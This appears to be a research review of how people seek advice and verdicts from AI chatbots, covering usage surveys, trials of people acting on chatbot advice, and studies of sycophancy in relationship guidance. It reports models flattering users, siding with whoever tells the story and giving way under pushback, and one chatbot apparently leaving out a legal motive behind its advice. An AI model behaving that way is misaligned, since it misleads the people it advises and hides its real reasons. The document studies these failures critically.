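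The tool then showed each donor charts of their own use, with examples from their history, under the headings "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". In their written comments, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One felt "a little gross", and another wondered whether they were giving away their autonomy to ChatGPT. Another said that they let AI make decisions for them under stress, and went back to figuring things out alone when life calmed down. Nineteen said they meant to ask less often to be told what to think or do, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

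Of the donors, 92% agreed that the report was accurate. This only partly confirms the labels, because a tidy chart with a few well-chosen examples is convincing whether or not the thousands of other labels are right. The headings weren't neutral either, since few people like to think they need to be told what to think. Even so, only 23 of the 52 donors said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 thought their use was about right. When the researchers asked how AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

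### What leads people to ask for a verdict

People often take personal questions to AI because it is convenient. Of the donors, 81% said they did so because it is there when they need it, 65% because it is faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% because it feels less judgmental.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask a human. They had 520 people discuss a real decision they faced, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a lost friend. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the others they were talking to another participant, who was in fact one of the same models playing a person. People sought a verdict in 20.0% of their messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed human. Of the 254 people in the second group, 68 found it hard to believe their partner was human, but the difference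 remained significant without them.

The comparison is confounded because a model that plays a person also writes differently. The gap was already present in each person's second message, after a single reply, with verdict requests at 16.9% and 7.9%. That makes people's expectations of AI a more likely cause but doesn't rule out the effect of that one reply. Among the people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask for a verdict. The experiment doesn't establish whether warmth makes people ask or whether people who ask a lot come to feel warmly.

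Their other study reused the logs of a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots, assigned at random. A sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the person thought, another pushed back, and a balanced one did neither. Verdict requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.4% of messages to the balanced one, so a chatbot's behaviour influences how often people ask for a verdict.

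But flattery is not clearly the cause, because the figure for the chatbot that pushed back was 5.5%. Both biased chatbots took sides, and people may ask for a position more often when the chatbot keeps giving one. The effect is only about one percentage point, and the trend over the three weeks did not differ significantly between the groups.

Users can also get verdicts they didn't ask for. Among the models tested, GPT-5.5 was the most likely to give one, even in reply to requests for help. Verdicts became less frequent when the prompt included a note that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, which anyone can add. But users may not prefer replies with fewer verdicts. The researchers retrained four small models to give fewer verdicts and showed 198 people pairs of replies. People asked which reply they preferred chose the retrained model's 46% of the time. Those asked which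 they would want for developing their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

### Advice and decisions at work

The donors asked for far more verdicts about work and learning (roughly 6,000) than about relationships and social life (roughly 1,300), because they sent more messages about work and learning. Requests for verdicts made up nearly the same share of both groups, at 14.7% of the 40,530 messages about work and learning and 14.8% of the 8,751 about relationships and social life. Requests for help made up 14.4% of the first group and 10.5% of the second.

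Large workplace surveys mostly measure whether people use AI at all, and don't make this distinction. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI in their job, 30% at least a few times a week and 15% daily, according to the Gallup poll that Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. They used it most often for writing, research and problem-solving. Gallup sells workplace consulting but has no AI model to promote, and its samples are large. The previous quarter's poll covered 23,717 employees and put use at 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

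OpenAI's researchers matched work-related ChatGPT messages to a US government list of work activities and found that "making decisions and solving problems" was among the top categories in nearly every occupation. David Deming, an economist who worked on the analysis, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that in sales it came first, ahead of selling. The category is broad, though, and covers both a manager asking which of two suppliers to drop and a technician asking why a printer won't connect.

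OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) separates messages that seek information from messages that ask ChatGPT to produce something. Outside work, seeking information is the largest category. At work, people mainly ask for a product, such as an edited text, some code or an analysis, and they do so more than twice as often as outside work. These requests can still influence decisions. When a manager asks for a table comparing four applicants, for example, the model chooses the columns and what goes in them. The figures come from accounts that individuals manage, and they probably underrepresent business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the page that publishes the underlying data.

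The research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks, and 20% said that AI now handles at least one that had previously gone to a coworker or contractor (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Delegating a task such as record-keeping doesn't necessarily involve asking for advice, however.

The available figures on advice come mainly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The most useful is a YouGov survey of 1,068 Australian employees, conducted between January and June 2026 for ELMO Software, an Australian company that sells software to HR departments. One in seven turned to AI for work advice before a manager or colleague, 42% went to a person first, and 44% said it depended on the task, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice* (2026). Among senior leaders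 and business owners, 26% would ask AI first. Employees' main reasons were speed (57%), convenience (44%) and better answers (44%). The overall picture is probably about right for Australia, because an outside pollster did the fieldwork and ELMO had no reason to exaggerate the most common response, that it depended on the task. The figure for senior leaders must rest on a much smaller group.

Other vendors report much higher numbers, largely because they asked different people or different questions:

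- Clarify Capital, a business lender, reports in Baynes's *I Asked AI Before My Boss* that 80% of knowledge workers have at some point taken a problem to AI before taking it to a colleague or boss. Having done this once is very different from doing it by default. The same survey has 21% pasting a boss's message into AI to "translate the tone", a workplace version of the question about the upset girlfriend. It is marketing material, and the percentages deserve little trust.
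- Adobe, which sells AI products to businesses, found that 54% of workers would rather use an AI agent than a manager or peer to draft a difficult or high-stakes message, as Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help* recounts. Everyone in the survey already used AI weekly, so the result says nothing about the many workers who don't.
- MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and brain training, surveyed over 22,000 employees in ten regions. In FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of regular AI users put questions to a chatbot that they would once have put to a colleague, and 59% of workers sought second opinions from colleagues less often than before. A large sample doesn't make people's memories of their old habits accurate, and the donors couldn't reliably rank even their last six months.

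The direction of these surveys' findings is believable even where the numbers are not, and it matters most when workers ask about things outside their own expertise. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzes more than 800,000 messages from US users and estimates that 43.5% of those tied to a particular occupation concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. For example, a small-business owner can now review a contract without a lawyer. This saves a fee, but if the model calls a clause harmless, the owner has to judge its reasons without the training to tell whether they are sound.

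## Two trials of people acting on a chatbot's advice

Chat logs don't show what people do after a conversation. A small-business owner who asks whether a contract clause is harmless may then sign the contract, call a lawyer anyway or forget about it, and the log would be the same in each case. Two British trials examined what people did or decided after consulting a chatbot. In one, researchers asked people two to three weeks after a conversation whether they had done what the chatbot suggested. In the other, researchers checked whether people had reached the right medical decision.

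### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the first trial, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, ran in July 2025. The institute recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through the survey site Prolific. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time. A randomly chosen comparison group, about one in nine participants, talked with it about a hobby instead.

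The researchers also varied GPT-4o's instructions for the people who discussed a problem. They tested three features, assigning each independently to half of these people, which made eight groups. One feature put more emphasis on safety, and another had GPT-4o give concrete steps instead of general advice. The third gave it the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem so that it could personalise its advice.

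About 95% of the participants came back for the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o had also offered suggestions to the hobby group without being instructed to, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

Only personalisation reliably changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suspect the effect is larger in real products, where a chatbot may remember hundreds of earlier conversations. Instructing the chatbot to give concrete steps led to slightly more suggestions but no clear increase in people acting on them.

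People followed advice about careers less often (64.8%) than advice about relationships (70.5%) or health (73.0%), perhaps because it is hard to change anything about a career in two weeks. All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers must have counted them differently.

### Serious problems and high stakes

The researchers measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with one that GPT-4o made from the transcript. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow advice about very severe ones, though 62% of people with such problems still said they had followed the advice.

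A serious problem can lead to a harmless suggestion, so the researchers measured the stakes of the advice separately. GPT-4o graded the main suggestion in each conversation on how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice reported following it, and the researchers found no clear difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice. They conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

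That conclusion is a bit too strong. Compliance did drop for the most severe problems, and the estimated effect of higher stakes was negative, with an interval that only just included zero. The researchers say themselves that most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues, so there is little data at the top of the scale. It's also unclear what counts as following high-stakes advice within three weeks. Someone GPT-4o advised to change careers might reasonably say they had followed the advice after updating a CV.

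### What the 75% can and cannot show

All of these figures depend on what people said they did. Luettgau and colleagues note that people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This is a serious concern, because Cheng and colleagues' donors were poor at ranking their own uses of AI.

Even if everyone answered honestly, the trial could not measure how much the chatbot changed what people did, because it had no comparison group of people with similar problems who got no advice. A man with a sore knee who already meant to see his doctor would count as following GPT-4o's advice to see his doctor, even though he would have gone anyway. The hobby group doesn't fill this role, because its members were following suggestions about something else. People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which is a small sign that the advice did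 more than repeat existing plans, but this is only a correlation. The 75.6% is best read as evidence that people take such advice seriously, not as the share of decisions that GPT-4o changed.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to avoid the problem of self-report. In June 2025, they offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with 117 doctors at a large public hospital in Sichuan. Patients used it before 17% of the visits for which they had access. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 87.6% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

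The patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. Access to the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Most patients never opened the chatbot, so the estimated effects on those who did are larger, at 27 and 16 points. This is stronger evidence than people's recollections that a chatbot's advice affects real decisions, though here it did so through a doctor who made the final decision.

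The chatbot's stated reasons in this trial may also have been incomplete. It warned about side effects and the risks of self-medication, but Chen and colleagues argue that developers' fear of being sued also pushes models away from recommending drugs. They infer this from the pattern of advice and from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which listed protecting the company from legal harm as one objective, though caution about antibiotics also protects patients. If they are right, some patients went without a prescription partly because of a legal concern that the chatbot didn't mention.

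### Was the advice safe, and did it help?

Luettgau and colleagues used a small model to screen every message from GPT-4o before the participant saw it. They had trained this model on about 6,300 pieces of advice that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. When it flagged a message, GPT-4o wrote a new one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

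This offers some reassurance about dangerous advice, but the review covered only flagged messages, so it missed any harmful ones the filter had passed. The professionals whose ratings trained the filter also often disagreed with each other. And the figure doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Telling someone to turn down an excellent job would be bad advice, but it wouldn't breach any professional's safety guidelines.

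The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Relative to where they had started, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation, by 0.09. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Personalised advice left people slightly better off at follow-up than advice without personal details, but no better off than a chat about hobbies. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short screening questions for depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a minority of people in a way the averages would miss.

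In their abstract, the researchers describe the early difference as a temporary reduction in well-being, but in their discussion they attribute it to a lift from talking about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either kind of conversation compares with no conversation. The claim in the paper's full title that the advice "does not improve their well-being" is true only in the sense that the advice did no more for people than chatting about a hobby.

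People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, but the difference was at least as large when the suggestion was about a hobby. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may take up suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are. Well-being after three weeks is also a crude test of whether a decision was right.

### Ten medical scenarios

The second trial, unlike the first, had right answers to compare participants' choices with. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They asked 1,298 UK adults to respond as though they had the symptoms at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide where to seek help, with options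 ranging from self-care to an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action in advance (The Star, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever sources they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no member of the public in between. The table combines results from the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), with the control group's scores from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

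| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

In these scenarios, people with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do, despite the chatbot's medical knowledge.

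Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the score for the models alone is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those requests. This is a fair objection to the first row, which is better read as a measure of what a model can do with a complete and well-organised description. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of people. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, so a person who followed their advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

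### Where the exchange broke down

According to heise, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with participants. Working from a participant's description instead of the full scenario therefore lowered the models' 94.9% by roughly 22 to 30 percentage points. At least another 30 points were lost between the chatbot's reply and the participant's final answer.

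The first loss came largely from missing information, because participants did not know which details mattered and tended to give them a few at a time. In the best-known example, two people were given the scenario with the bleed around the brain, a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and that they rest in a dark room, advice that could be fatal to someone with a real haemorrhage.

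Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why such small changes in wording made so much difference. The pair is only a loose counterfactual test, since the two people wrote their own messages. A sudden headache is a recognised warning sign of a bleed, so GPT-4o may have been right to treat the two descriptions differently, but it should have asked the second person how the headache had started. Migraine is a plausible explanation for a terrible headache with sensitivity to light, and someone without medical training would have had little reason to question it.

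Doctors spend much of a consultation on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that answers the first message skips most of that questioning. The same weakness could affect advice about a job or a relationship, where people also don't know which details matter and no panel of experts will point out what they missed.

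The second loss happened after the model gave a right answer. Rebecca Payne, a GP who worked on the trial, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice the relevant diagnosis or remember it when they summarised their conclusions. The replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, so participants had to pick the right condition from a list without the knowledge to do it. This is a problem for the proposal to treat a model's reasons as arguments for the user to weigh, at least in medicine, where many users cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one.

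Bean and colleagues compared their results with scores on multiple-choice medical exams and with conversations in which another model played the patient. Neither predicted when real people would go wrong.

### Why people complied

Three-quarters of the people in one trial said they had done what the chatbot suggested, while many in the medical trial failed to adopt a correct diagnosis that was on their screen. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the trials measured different things. GPT-4o usually gave several suggestions in the first trial, and someone who had tried the easiest could probably say they had followed its advice. Participants in the medical trial had to find the right suggestion. Those who missed it may have followed the chatbot just as closely by accepting another condition from the same reply. A wrong final answer can therefore come from relying too much on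 a bad suggestion or too little on a good one. The first trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, cannot separate these at all, because its participants' problems had no known correct answers.

Neither trial isolates the effect of the model's stated reasons. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same recommendation and vary the explanation, as some other experiments have done. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o personal details, both its suggestions and its reasons could change. People may have complied more because the advice suited them better, as the researchers guess, or because reasons that mentioned their circumstances were more convincing.

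The transcripts give only weak evidence about whether GPT-4o's explanations led people to follow its advice. The researchers counted how many of its messages contained advice, but classed explanations without a recommendation as "other". People who followed the advice had not received longer messages on average than people who didn't. If longer messages contain more explanation, this suggests that extra explanation did little to make people follow the advice, but length is a very rough measure of reasoning. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o flattered them more during the conversation, although its overall sycophancy score made no clear difference.

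So the 75.6% could include people who were persuaded by GPT-4o's reasons, people who found the suggestion easy to try and people who had been meaning to do it for months. Asking them would not settle who belonged to which group. Bean and colleagues' participants did have to explain their conclusions, according to Science News, but the stockings study gives reason to doubt such explanations.

### Newer models and newer trials

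The models in both trials date from 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026. Their scores should not be applied to current chatbots, but some of the weaknesses depend less on the model than others do. Better medical knowledge could hardly have improved the 94.9%, but the models had plenty of room to improve at choosing the right course of action. A model that asks about the onset of a headache before it answers would address the first loss, and one that commits to a clear recommendation might reduce the second. Payne responds to the objection about old models by saying that studies of newer ones in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. For personal advice, people may follow current products with longer memories more often than they followed GPT-4o, if the effect of personalisation grows with the amount of personal information.

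The closest repeat of the medical trial took place in China between April and July 2025. Its registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, gives no results but describes a comparison between DeepSeek and ordinary search engines, with 6,360 adults and 48 short medical cases. Participants answered first without help and then again after using their assigned tool. This improves on the British design because it shows how much each person's answer changed. However, the researchers excluded anyone who took less than six minutes with DeepSeek or less than three with a search engine. This rule may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group, which could favour the model.

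*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers a larger set of conversations with a newer system. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. It compared two chatbots designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a third that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the specialised chatbots' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users of those chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging for the missing-information problem, since a structured conversation can draw out details that a patient would not think to mention. But participants gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, so the ratings do not show whether anyone made a better decision.

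No one appears to have repeated Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice with a 2026 model.

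## Relationship advice that sides with the person asking

A chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel. The doctors in the British medical trial could decide in advance what a person with each set of symptoms should do, but no panel knows what an absent partner or sister would have added to the story. If the model simply sides with the user, the user will have trouble noticing.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimated how often Claude sides with the person asking. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier then identified about 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they personally should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

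Another classifier checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations are much more common than spiritual ones, and these figures imply that they make up about a third of all sycophantic conversations. In some sycophantic relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

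Anthropic studied its own product, using its own definition of sycophancy and a Claude model as the grader. Staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand. A grader that shares Claude's biases could miss one-sided answers that an outsider would catch, so the true rates may be higher. The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same model graded every topic.

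### When the user argues back

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when a user objects and it has heard only that user's side.

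That is plausible, but part of the gap comes from how sycophancy was measured. The classifier checks, among other things, whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion in a conversation where nobody challenges it. Relationship conversations also had more pushback and more sycophancy, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

A model can also be right to change its answer after an objection. Suppose Claude thinks a user's partner has a fair complaint about a cancelled trip, and the user replies that the partner had already agreed to cancel. That is new information, whereas "you don't know him like I do" is only pressure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several common methods of training models to resist pressure can make them worse at responding to new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context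 Updating?* (2026) found a similar pattern on factual questions, where models that deferred less to users also deferred less to experts and textbooks. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that models with room to reason in their replies corrected mistakes more than they gave in to pressure. In a quarrel, though, both the original account and the new facts come from the user, who has a stake in the answer, and the model can't check either.

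### Retraining Claude on invented scenarios

Anthropic's researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They then made up relationship scenarios that included these kinds of pushback. In training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave.

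The researchers then stress-tested the resulting models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, and gave part of each one to the new model as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes it harder for the model to change course, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics.

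In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wavered after the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the invented scenarios, because many other things change between models. The stress test uses deliberately hard cases, so its results can't be compared directly with the original 25% rate. Transcripts also can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

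### Comparing models with human judges

Anthropic's study had no human advisers for comparison. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared eleven models with people. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also sided with the person in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature.

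The paper's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47), which would mean the models affirmed users about 87% of the time on ordinary advice. If it were a relative increase, that rate would be only about 58%.

The forum result overstates the contrast, because the human rate is zero by design. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), 200 people read posts where both the forum's top comment and a model had blamed the poster, and they still cleared the poster 27% of the time. However, Cheng and colleagues report that their result also holds when paid crowdworkers provide the human baseline.

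The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the forum posts, from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the poster that they had done nothing wrong, because their intention to clean up was "commendable" and it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Both reasons refer to things in the post, but GPT-4o also adopted the poster's assumption that the missing bins were the park's failing, and its verdict depends on that assumption.

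### How one conversation changes people's view of a conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such replies on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to disapprove of them.

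Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed the average rating compared with the critical ones.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
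| Imagined conflict (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but willingness to repair still fell by about 10%. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

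These experiments had no neutral group because when the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The results therefore show a difference between approval and disapproval, but not how much of it came from sycophancy making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Both groups also reported intentions, which may not last.

People preferred the endorsing chatbot. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the three-week experiment described earlier, participants also asked a sycophantic chatbot for slightly more verdicts than a balanced one. People often called the endorsing models "objective", "fair" or "honest", although these models were set to approve of whatever the person had done. In the second experiment, endorsement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser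 as more objective. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

### The same quarrel told by both sides

Suppose Owen cancels on his sister Kate's fortieth birthday dinner two hours beforehand because of a work deadline. Kate writes in the family group chat that he always puts work first, and Owen leaves the chat. This quarrel and the replies below are invented examples.

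Owen tells a chatbot that his sister Kate shamed him in front of their family over a deadline he couldn't move, and asks who should apologise. The chatbot replies that Kate should, because he let her know before the dinner, he had no real choice, and she could have spoken to him privately. In a separate conversation, Kate writes that her brother dropped out of her fortieth birthday dinner at the last minute, then stormed off when she said she was hurt. The chatbot replies that Owen should apologise, because the occasion mattered, two hours' notice gave her no time to rearrange anything, and he punished her for being honest.

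All six reasons are sensible comments on the facts. But the verdict reversed when the narrator changed, and neither explanation includes the fact that the model had only one person's version. Owen could check his three reasons, find them all true, and not know that Kate had received the opposite answer.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) swapped the narrator this way in 1,591 forum posts where the community had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then judged both versions, answering only whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, they found neither narrator in the wrong in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

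In one pair of accounts, a daughter refused to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing" during an argument. GPT-4o judged the narrator not at fault in both versions, while Gemini judged the mother at fault in both. When the models could write full replies, they accepted both narrators' framing of events in 76% of pairs.

Most such studies query the models through an API, the connection software developers use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 pairs in May 2026, using both an API and the websites that ordinary users see. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model cleared both narrators.

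| Model | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

For the three American models, the public version found neither side at fault about twice as often. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their consumer products extra instructions to be warm, but they can't confirm this from their study, and DeepSeek's public version found neither side at fault less often.

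These rates probably overstate the problem. Each narrator asks about their own conduct, and in some quarrels nobody did anything very bad, but the models had to choose between two labels that don't allow for that verdict. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only the accurate ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Lost details can justify a different verdict, as when a mother's version no longer includes the insult and she deserves a kinder one. Klem and Peters also told the models not to explain their answers, so their results show conflicting verdicts but not the reasons the models would have given.

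Isley and colleagues ran a narrower test that gave a more favourable result. They retold forum posts neutrally in the third person and measured whether models then blamed the poster more. On their scale, 0.5 means the retelling made no difference on balance. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so these newer models do not seem to favour people merely because they tell the story in the first person.

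But a neutral retelling still contains the facts the poster chose to include. If someone rewrote Owen's message in the third person, it would still focus on the public shaming and leave out how little notice he gave. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, although the newer models may also be better.

A model can therefore side with the asker in two ways. It may favour whoever is talking, and then the facts it lists about the quarrel hide the real cause of its verdict. Or it may judge fairly from a slanted account, and then the facts it lists may really have decided the verdict, but the user selected them. The explanation doesn't show which happened, and in both cases the user needs to hear the other side. A judge has suggested that ChatGPT similarly gave its users the reasons they wanted in a dispute over cancelled humanities grants.

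### Support, bluntness and bad apologies

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy is ordinary tact. Isley and colleagues rewrote blunt human comments from the forum so that they acknowledged the poster's feelings but still said the poster was in the wrong. Readers rated the new versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen. This held even for readers who also blamed the poster. Yet such rewrites scored as more sycophantic on standard measures.

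This is a good objection to measures that count validation or softened criticism, but it has less force against the swapped-narrator tests, which count only verdicts. It also does little to weaken Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which endorsement changed people's views whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

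A model that contradicts the user can be just as overconfident. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three models from early 2025 about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. Only 9 of 72 replies left the question open. Claude told a student who feared a teacher's low opinion that they were "probably reading too much into it", though it had no way to check. The study is small and only one author coded the replies, but its examples show why less agreement doesn't guarantee better judgment.

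Apologising isn't always right either. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI responds to coercive control, opens with a woman whose partner demands to see her location at all times. She asks a chatbot to write a letter apologising for refusing. A model that encouraged her to repair the relationship would be helping him control her. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the researchers had only each participant's account, so they couldn't know which participants owed anyone an apology.

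### What better guidance might look like

A model can reach a verdict before adjusting its tone. When Isley and colleagues only told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its verdicts shifted towards the user and its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it write its answer first and then reword it without changing the conclusion, the score was 0.48 and the reply was still much warmer. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the same pattern.

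Neutrality alone does not make relationship advice useful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) describes a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months and asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. Answering "Both options have merit" sounds respectful but does not help the parent decide. A useful answer would address whether the fights follow a pattern the couple could change, whether both partners are willing to attend therapy, how each choice would affect the children, and whether anyone is afraid.

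The model should also acknowledge that it has only one person's account, and it can ask what the other person would say. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young American adults, wanted AI "not to make the other person feel like a villain".

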